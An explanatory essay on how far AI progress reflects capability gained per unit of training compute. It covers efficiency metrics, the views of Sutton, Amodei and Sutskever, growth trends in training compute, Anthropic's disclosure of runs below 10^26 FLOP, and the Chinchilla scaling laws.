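# Converting compute into intelligence: how far AI progress reflects capability gained per unit of computation

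## The claim that AI progress is the conversion of compute into intelligence

Today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and sequences of actions. A model holds billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer changes these numbers a little at a time until the model's output improves, so nobody writes out the rules the model follows. All of this is arithmetic, and "compute" is the amount of arithmetic it takes. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP); one multiplication is one FLOP. Large training runs in 2026 use about 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. A chip sustaining 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26, so developers spread the job over tens of thousands of chips and finish within months.

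Since the 2000s, the compute that goes into the largest models has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the models have become far more capable. Many people in the field therefore see AI development as converting compute into intelligence, so that progress depends on how much compute goes in and how much intelligence developers get out of it. The claim is appealing, but people who repeat it can mean quite different things.

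### What the compute pays for

Most accounts of training begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large collection of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

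loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came first, and so on through all N tokens. A lower loss is better. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same measure on another scale, as e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step.

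A model that predicts text better can also compress it into a smaller file. By a theorem of Claude Shannon's, an ideal code uses about −log₂ p bits for a token with predicted probability p. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore describes pretraining loss as the ability of raw models to compress the information in text. Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

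Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks, and a reward for the result determines how its weights change. According to Kaplan, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. After training, each answer also uses FLOP, called inference compute, and a model that reasons at length before it answers uses more. Training compute, as researchers usually count it, includes all the FLOP that went into one finished model but excludes experiments and failed runs.

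### Why "intelligence per FLOP" is not a ratio

Capability, unlike FLOP, has no natural unit or natural zero. The conversion rate is therefore hard to express as intelligence divided by FLOP, the way fuel economy is expressed as kilometres divided by litres.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If he is right, and training compute stands for those resources, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has an intelligence of 25 and one trained with 10^26 has 26, an improvement of 4%. But if compute is counted in units of 10^20 FLOP, the same two models score 5 and 6, an improvement of 20%, so the percentage depends on the choice of unit. Dividing intelligence by FLOP also gives the better model only about a tenth as much intelligence per operation as the weaker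 one.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts, and he treats Altman as its clearest proponent. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence as a measurable capacity had to mean, at the start, the capacity to do well in an intelligence test. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected about seventy expert definitions, and Brock notes that no two quite agreed.

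Researchers avoid much of this difficulty by turning the question round. They fix a level of capability, say a certain loss or a certain benchmark score, and ask how much training compute each method needs to reach it:

compute efficiency gain = (FLOP the old method needs) ÷ (FLOP the new method needs)

This measurement divides one FLOP count by another, so the result has no units. If the old method needs 10^26 FLOP to reach a given capability and the new one needs 10^25, the gain is 10. Rescaling capability doesn't change the gain as long as the models stay in the same order. Brock's complaint therefore applies more to the slogan than to the measurement, which requires knowing only when two models are equally capable, not how much intelligence each has.

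Which of two models is more capable can depend on the test, since one may be better at proofs and the other at conversation. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines reasoning models whose developers publish the weights. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, still rose over time at about half the pace of the open-weight frontier. A researcher who measured progress by pretraining loss alone would count none of that gain. The term "conversion rate" suggests the amount of capability that a given amount of compute yields, but in practice it refers to the compute saved in reaching a given level on a chosen measure.

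### Moving along the curve and shifting it

With a yardstick in place, one can plot capability against training compute and get a curve. A developer can then do better in two ways. Take an invented benchmark on which each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, and a newer method that needs a tenth of the compute:

| Training compute | Score, older method | Score, newer method |
|---|---|---|
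| 10^24 FLOP | 50 | 60 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 60 | 70 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 | 80 |

A laboratory that uses 10^25 FLOP with the older method scores 60. It can reach 70 either by using ten times as much compute, which is a move along the curve, or by adopting the newer method with the same compute, which shifts the curve. If it does both, it scores 80, which would have taken 10^27 FLOP with the older method.

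That last figure is the laboratory's effective compute, the training compute it used (10^26) multiplied by the compute efficiency gain over a reference method (10). Effective compute lets researchers put bigger budgets and better methods on one scale. In orders of magnitude, the two gains add, one from the budget and one from the method.

Real curves of capability against compute do shift. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.788 million hours of processor time on H800 chips. The final run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million hours, eleven times as many, on the more powerful H100. Yet DeepSeek-V3 at least matched the Meta model on many standard benchmarks. Chip-hours are only a rough stand-in for FLOP, and final runs leave out the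 experiments that led up to them, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to those limitations alone.

The shift need not be the same at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers in which a mixture-of-experts design, where only part of the network works on each token, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. This makes it harder to separate the effects of budgets and methods. If a laboratory adopted the design at the smaller scale and then only bought more chips until it reached the larger one, its efficiency gain would rise from 1.1 to 4, and it would appear to have improved its methods even though it had invented nothing new.

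### Three readings of the claim

On the accounting reading, the claim is true by definition. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, and the efficiency gain is the compute the reference method would have needed to match the new model, divided by actual compute. Actual compute cancels, so effective compute is simply the new model's capability expressed in FLOP of the reference method. If someone discovered a principle of learning that had nothing to do with scale, it would count as a very large efficiency gain, and AI progress would still be "growth in effective compute". Economists do something similar when they label as productivity the part of economic growth that capital and labour do not explain. This kind of accounting is legitimate, but it does not predict anything.

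Measuring progress as compute saved assumes that the reference method could have reached the new capability with some amount of compute, however large. If no amount would have been enough, the saving is undefined. The assumption is safe for small steps between similar methods, but much less so when comparing a 2026 model with the methods of 2012.

The supply reading holds that the growing supply of compute drives progress and that particular methods matter little, since some adequate method is always available. This claim can be false. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, came close to making it in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced. Karpathy wrote that better algorithms became "a bonus, not a necessity" once the GPT-3 paper had shown that a bigger model got better at a wide range of practical tasks. He immediately added that this might not be true forever, but that it was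 for the time being, in a very practical sense.

On the efficiency reading, methods matter a great deal because they multiply compute. A method that needs a tenth of the compute is worth as much as a tenfold compute budget, and it costs less. In remarks that appear in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in a personal capacity that efficiency gains, as opposed to absolute compute, seem to be a very large component of the recent acceleration in AI research and development.

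If the supply of chips were frozen, progress would soon stall on the supply reading, but on the efficiency reading it would continue, perhaps more slowly, for as long as researchers kept finding savings. Davidson's mixture-of-experts example shows why past data do not easily settle which reading is right. If the best methods help only at large scale, freezing the supply of chips would also end part of what now looks like progress in methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from scaling up a handful of such methods, and that most of the progress in software might really be progress in data quality.

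### Where the claim comes from

The idea is older than language models. New Savanna (2026) quotes an essay by a computer-vision researcher who calls it the Compute Theory of Everything and traces it to Hans Moravec's "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" (1976). The researcher came to the idea through his own work at Oxford, where he spent months crafting architectures with built-in assumptions about images. In early 2021, a simple system beat them because it used far more pretraining compute.

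The best-known text in the tradition, Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), is about such experiences. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation win in the end, and by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. In his view, researchers work as if their computers would never improve, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to get ahead. But over slightly more time than a typical project lasts, massively more computation becomes available and the hand-built knowledge loses its value. In his chess example, massive, deep search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, dismaying the many researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

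In the essay, Sutton advises researchers to choose methods that keep improving as compute grows. In the terms of the last section, he prefers methods whose curves keep rising over methods that start higher and then flatten. People often cite the essay for the supply reading, and his line that only "the leveraging of computation" matters in the long run does sound like that. But it is methods that leverage computation, and Sutton nowhere suggests that any method will do.

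Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, had reached a similar view earlier, in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates it to 2017 (he also remembers that OpenAI's first GPT model had just come out, which would make it 2018). He restated it in February 2026 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview that appeared as Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*. Cleverness and new techniques do not matter very much, he said, and only a few things do. He thought he had listed seven:

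1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and breadth of the data
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can scale up enormously, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
6. and 7. normalisation and conditioning, which keep the arithmetic numerically stable so that the compute "flows" without running into problems

Only one of the seven items on the list is raw compute, though the length of training is arguably another form of it. Two items concern data, and the other three concern methods, though unglamorous ones. The document is therefore best read as a claim that compute produces intelligence under certain conditions, together with a bet that those conditions are few and already known. The third item matters most to the argument between the readings. If Epoch AI is right that better data account for most software progress, the same improvement is a basic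 ingredient on Amodei's list and an efficiency gain in Epoch AI's accounts, so two people could agree on every fact and still disagree over whether "methods" had mattered.

Amodei told Patel that he still holds the hypothesis and has seen little that conflicts with it. He thinks RL now shows the same pattern as pretraining, with scores on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has also argued in many interviews that compute is what limits progress.

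OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a similar but distinct claim. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that modern AI may look from a distance like a diverse set of techniques that each target a specific capability. In his view, the techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from a simpler process, "training a compressor" on a very large corpus of data. Pachocki therefore locates the source of intelligence in compression. A laboratory can improve a compressor with more FLOP, better data or a better architecture, so his view fits the efficiency reading as well as the supply reading. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), he also concedes that letting models reason step by step raises their capabilities drastically without lowering the loss, so compression cannot explain all the capability gained from compute.

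### The case that scale is not enough

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped start the era of scaling as a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI. In November 2025 he told Patel that this era was ending. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies had a recipe that reliably turned compute and data into better models. But pretraining data are finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was returning to research, now with much bigger computers.

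Sutskever's underlying complaint was that models generalise poorly. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for ten thousand hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for a hundred hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He said current models are an even more extreme version of the first.

Pretraining is still yielding gains. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But Sutskever never said that models would stop improving, and if new ideas produced the acceleration, it supports his view. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates, and Raschka would like to see them plotted against training FLOP. Until someone publishes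 that chart, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from using compute more efficiently.

The most interesting opponent is Sutton himself. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he insists that all learning is continual, whereas today's models learn in a special phase and then largely stop. According to the interview's summary, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. This is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, because someone can believe that the winning methods are those that make the most of computation and still think the industry has picked the wrong ones. Oak Lab's target is a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning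 and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain, which would require a far better rate of converting compute into intelligence.

Patel put a sharper version of the worry to Amodei as a possible paraphrase of Sutton, though he did not claim that Sutton would accept it. In this version, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and purpose-built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. It holds that the need to train in these skills suggests developers are scaling the wrong thing.

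The sample-efficiency objection is that models need far more data than people do. Someone who heard speech at 150 words a minute through every waking moment for twenty years would hear about a billion words, while pretraining uses trillions of tokens. This is a gap in data rather than compute, and a learner might need few examples because it does a great deal of calculation on each. The objection therefore does not by itself prove that models waste FLOP, but it does suggest that much better methods exist, with the human brain as an example. That is compatible with the efficiency reading but challenges the supply reading, which holds that existing methods are good enough.

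Amodei first replied to Patel that RL raises no special problem. He recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of literary text, generalised poorly, and that generalisation came only with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad scrape of the internet. Given a list of house prices and floor areas, GPT-2 could roughly perform linear regression, a task it had never seen in that form. He thinks RL is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code to many other tasks. The practice environments are meant to provide breadth rather than cover every task, just as a large corpus was never meant to show the model every possible sentence.

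Amodei then granted that sample efficiency is "a genuine puzzle", but guessed that it probably does not matter. A model starts from random weights, while a human brain starts with regions and connections that evolution has already shaped, so on his view the trillions of training tokens provide something that people inherit. He places pretraining, and RL with it, somewhere between human evolution and individual human learning. He places what a model learns from the text in its context, which can run to a million tokens, between long-term and short-term human learning.

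The reply is reasonable, but it is an analogy and yields no numbers. It may also overstate how much evolution could have passed down. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each is less than a gigabyte, far less than the weights of a large model. Perhaps a compact starting point is exactly what is so hard to find. If so, somebody might find it once and then train models on a small fraction of today's data, and the puzzle would matter a great deal.

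Patel also asked why companies spend so much on teaching models to use particular programs such as Slack if models already learn efficiently from whatever is in front of them. Amodei answered again that the aim is to generalise, not to cover each skill. His answer explains why a developer would want many environments, but not how many are enough, or whether broad training needs to happen only once, much as evolution did, or must be repeated for each new kind of work.

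## How training compute has grown since the 2000s

In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal published one of the first neural language models, which they had trained on 40 processors for about three weeks. Training took on the order of 10^15 FLOP, which one modern AI chip can perform in a few seconds. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used several hundred billion times as much compute.

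| Year | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Bengio and colleagues' language model | about 10^15 |
| 2012 | AlexNet (image recognition) | 5 × 10^17 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (the board game Go) | 2 × 10^23 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | about 10^21 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| February 2025 | Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 |

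The figures from GPT-4 onwards are Epoch AI's estimates, and some are much firmer than others.

### From Moore's law to fivefold growth a year

Until about 2010, training compute grew roughly as fast as computers improved. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues studied 123 notable machine-learning systems and found that compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, growing about 1.5-fold a year. This is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and is what one would expect if researchers kept spending about the same amount on newer machines. At that rate, compute grows 64-fold in a decade, while the compute used to train recent language models has grown that much in under three years.

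AlexNet helped end the period of slow growth in training compute. Three researchers in Toronto trained it in 2012 on two graphics cards meant for video games, and it won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. This gave other groups a reason to buy graphics chips, and soon to buy them in large numbers.

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, found in *AI and Compute* (2018) that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. That pace didn't last. If it had, the largest run of mid-2020 would have used nearly 10^26 FLOP, about 300 times as much as GPT-3, which came out around then.

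Amodei and Hernandez had fitted their trend to a small number of models, including AlphaGo Zero, which learned from millions of games against itself and used far more compute than most systems of its day. With more systems, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, which is fourfold growth per year. They argued that in late 2015 companies began to train some models with 10 to 100 times the compute of ordinary ones. They analyzed these models separately and found that their compute doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

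For language models, the estimate has since risen a little. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes a trend of 4.6 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives 5 times a year since 2020 for frontier language models, a doubling every 5.2 months. Compute among the five largest models has grown about 10,000-fold over that period. Epoch AI puts the 90% interval for the yearly rate at 4 to 6 times, which over six years compounds to total growth of about 4,000-fold at the low end and 47,000-fold at the high end.

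### How researchers estimate a run's FLOP

If a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, the estimate is simple:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the parameter. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those are counted. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

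A second method starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or other chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, so 95 days at full speed would give 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At one-third utilisation, the total would be 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's figure.

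The two methods can be checked against each other. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would have produced about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. The estimate based on parameter count is consistent with this if utilisation was about 35%, which is plausible.

Many leading developers publish none of these inputs, so outsiders have to infer training compute from indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train, a ninefold range, based on Anthropic's remark that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

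For some models with undisclosed training compute, Epoch AI has to infer it from capability. Its researchers take models with known training compute, fit a curve of benchmark score against compute, and read off the compute that matches the other model's score. When they tested the method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5. The largest error among the examples they list was for DeepSeek-V2, where the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

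When a model's training compute is inferred from its benchmark scores, a model that gets unusually good results from its compute will appear to have used more than it did, and a disappointing model will appear to have used less. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, was inferred this way, and many people found that model disappointing, so the true figure may well be higher. Because such estimates assume a typical rate of converting compute into intelligence, they can't serve as evidence of what that rate was.

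### More chips, longer runs and better chips

A developer can enlarge a training run by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI finds that the duration of frontier language-model runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by 1.4 leaves a factor of about 3.6 for the chips. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, is about three times as fast as the A100, from 2020, which suggests that each chip improved by a factor of very roughly 1.5 a year. That would mean the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

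At these rates, longer training runs account for about a fifth of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that they account for about a third since 2018. The two estimates cover different periods and neither is precise, but the increase in the number of chips was probably the largest factor since 2020.

The same growth can also be split by money. Epoch AI reports that the cost of training has grown by 3.5 times a year and that chip performance per dollar has grown by 1.49 times a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the observed 5. (Run length should not go in again as a third factor, because occupying the same chips for longer already costs more.)

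The match is less impressive than it looks. The performance figure covers only the years since 2023, while the compute trend goes back to 2020. The figure also averages over uneven progress, since performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 1.35 times a year, the product would be 4.7. The two sides of the comparison are also not fully independent, because cost estimates for a training run usually start from its chip-hours, which are also used to estimate its FLOP.

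Still, on any of these figures, most of the growth came from higher spending. Measured in orders of magnitude, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for one quarter. Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* rested on the falling cost of computation. That cost has kept falling, but the recent pace comes much more from investors' willingness to pay for bigger runs, and budgets can't grow 3.5-fold every year indefinitely.

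### Limits on run length and chip supply

Run length has a limit of its own, because a developer who starts early must start with older chips and older methods. Suppose the aim is to have the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of length T gets more computing time as T grows, but it also begins further in the past. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, then

result ∝ T × e^(−gT)

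and this is largest when T = 1/g. Take the rates that Epoch AI uses, 3 times a year for methods and 1.35 times a year for hardware. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year, and the best run lasts about 8.6 months. Epoch AI's median is the same, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If durations keep growing at the present rate, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, though the 90% interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029.

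Faster progress lowers the limit. If methods improved tenfold a year, the best run would last less than five months. But the formula assumes that a run keeps the chips and methods it began with. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through with some engineering effort, and a developer that can also change its methods midway has less reason to wait. If runs stop getting longer while the other trends continue, training compute will grow by about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, unless developers compensate by adding chips faster.

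The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The largest runs can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a bigger share of it, since their share is still small. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so a run of that size would use roughly 1% of it.

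The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. At 35% utilisation, it alone could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. By late 2026, the size of the largest run therefore depends less on the supply of chips than on whether their owners think one enormous run is the best use of them.

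### GPT-5 and Grok 4

GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used very roughly 100 times the training compute of the model before. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP or more. Instead, the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in 2025 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out only months earlier.

By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would have used about half of them for three months, which he told Transformer "would be pretty irresponsible", since the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. He also believes OpenAI was dismayed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

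Companies had also found that extra training after pretraining, aimed at reasoning, gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the compute. An Epoch AI article on GPT-5's training compute attributes the smaller run to this, and predicts that OpenAI will return to larger runs once it works out how to scale this later training productively. You expected no pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

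GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped working. OpenAI had a cheaper option and was short of chips, so it would have made the same choice even if pretraining still worked well. But GPT-5 counts against the idea that the leading model is always the one trained with the most compute.

Grok 4's training run is the largest known, yet according to Transformer, people did not judge the model markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that its developer, xAI, had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Observers usually suspect that xAI lacked the better methods its rivals had paid to develop. Outsiders cannot test this properly, but a developer with equally good methods and much more compute should have had a clear lead.

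Grok 4 is also more than a year old. If the record had grown fivefold a year since July 2025, the largest training run of December 2026 would have used nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Someone may have trained such a model without disclosing how much compute it used, or growth in the largest runs may have slowed.

### Anthropic's runs below 10^26 FLOP

机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes a 4 December 2026 post by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief architect. McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP.

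McCandlish's claim covers "most" of the year's models, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Kaplan's article of the same day adds that in many cases they used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on social media that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning (RL), so Anthropic did not get a small number by leaving out a large RL stage.

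But "most" allows exceptions, and the exceptions may be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with larger runs for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. He thinks the models below the threshold include several earlier versions of Opus. His working estimate for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. These are guesses, and Nesov revised some of his own after the disclosure. He had put the original Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and now thinks they may have taken half the hardware he had assumed. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model that the disclosure does not cover, was 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch labelled it "speculative", and it now looks more likely to be too high than too low.

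The disclosure is surprising even with the exceptions. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP used at most about five times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Three years of fivefold annual growth would have made the factor 125. In March 2025, according to a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic had said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be "much bigger". Some surely are, but a frontier developer evidently released capable models for most of 2026 without greatly increasing training compute. Epoch AI last updated its fivefold trend a month before this news, and the trend depends on the kind of estimates for undisclosed models that McCandlish says run high.

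According to 机器之心, Kaplan's explanation is that capability has grown mainly because of better algorithms. He thinks a developer that didn't limit its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. Kaplan has a stake in this forecast. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for their rules on frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that it should be 10^25. Evidence that strong models fall below the present threshold helps Anthropic's case. That is a reason to read "most" literally, but not to doubt the numbers, which Anthropic knows and outsiders don't.

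A training run's compute total can also leave out earlier compute that contributed to the model. If a developer trains a very large model and then trains a smaller one partly on its outputs, the smaller model's figure does not normally include the larger model's compute. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have benefited from the larger Mythos 5 in this way.

### One run and a company's whole research compute

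Kaplan says compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. Growth in spending supports his view. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

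A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 80 million H100-hours, extrapolating from Llama 3.1 405B. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is $200 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent in a single quarter.

Much of the rest serves customers, but a great deal goes into research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or answering users. OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion that year. If GPT-4.5 took the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI infers, its final run would have cost around $130 million at the same rental price, less than 3% of the research total. Even if that estimate is five times too low, the share would be only 13%.

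The way a company divides its compute changes as it gains users. Transformer cites one estimate that OpenAI uses 44% of its compute to answer users, which leaves only about half for training and experiments together. Outsiders have had to piece such figures together from leaks and accounts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's compute allocation among three measures that it now publishes.

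Experiments use so much compute partly because a mistake in a big run is expensive. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers want to be sure they have the algorithm right before they commit to the large run. Researchers therefore train many smaller models to compare methods, most of which never reach users. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI argues that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are counted, since OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

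Whether the compute behind AI progress appears to have grown can therefore depend on whether one counts only final training runs or all the compute a company uses. If only final runs count, Anthropic's progress in 2026 seems to come from better methods rather than scale. But the company's total compute use was several times higher than a year before, and some of that compute went into finding the better methods. An efficiency gain that takes a billion dollars of experiments to discover is still an efficiency gain, but discovering it required compute, and a company with far fewer chips might not have found it.

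## What extra compute buys in pretraining

Pretraining is unusually predictable because the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute increases. Developers can therefore test a method on small models and fit the curve to those runs before committing to a large one. The curve also shows diminishing returns, with each additional unit of compute reducing the loss by less than the one before.

### How compute lowers the loss

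A developer can spend pretraining compute on a larger model or on more text. The rule used above to estimate training runs ties the two together:

C ≈ 6ND

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling either N or D doubles C.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and set the pattern for later work. They trained models with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters on web text, and found that when compute C was used optimally, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by 11%. They saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it had to do so before the loss reached zero.

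Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

It is usually called the Chinchilla formula, after the model the team built to test it. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no model can be sure whether "I really like" will be followed by "chocolate" or "coffee". A/N^α is the penalty for using a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. The exponents set how quickly the penalties shrink as N and D grow. With α at 0.34, doubling the model's size removes about a fifth of the first penalty. The two penalties add up to the reducible loss, the only part of the loss that more compute can lower.

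### The best split between parameters and tokens

A fixed budget fixes the product of N and D, so a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to train it on about 1% fewer tokens. The first penalty then falls by about α percent and the second rises by about β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in the same ratio at every budget, which means that N^α has to grow in step with D^β. Combining this with ND = C/6 gives

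N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Substituting either result into its own penalty gives the same power of C, so the whole reducible loss follows it:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, before rounding, were α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which give a combined exponent of 0.155. Training a model 2.9 times as large on 3.5 times as many tokens takes ten times the compute and cuts the reducible loss by 30%, since 10^−0.155 is 0.70.

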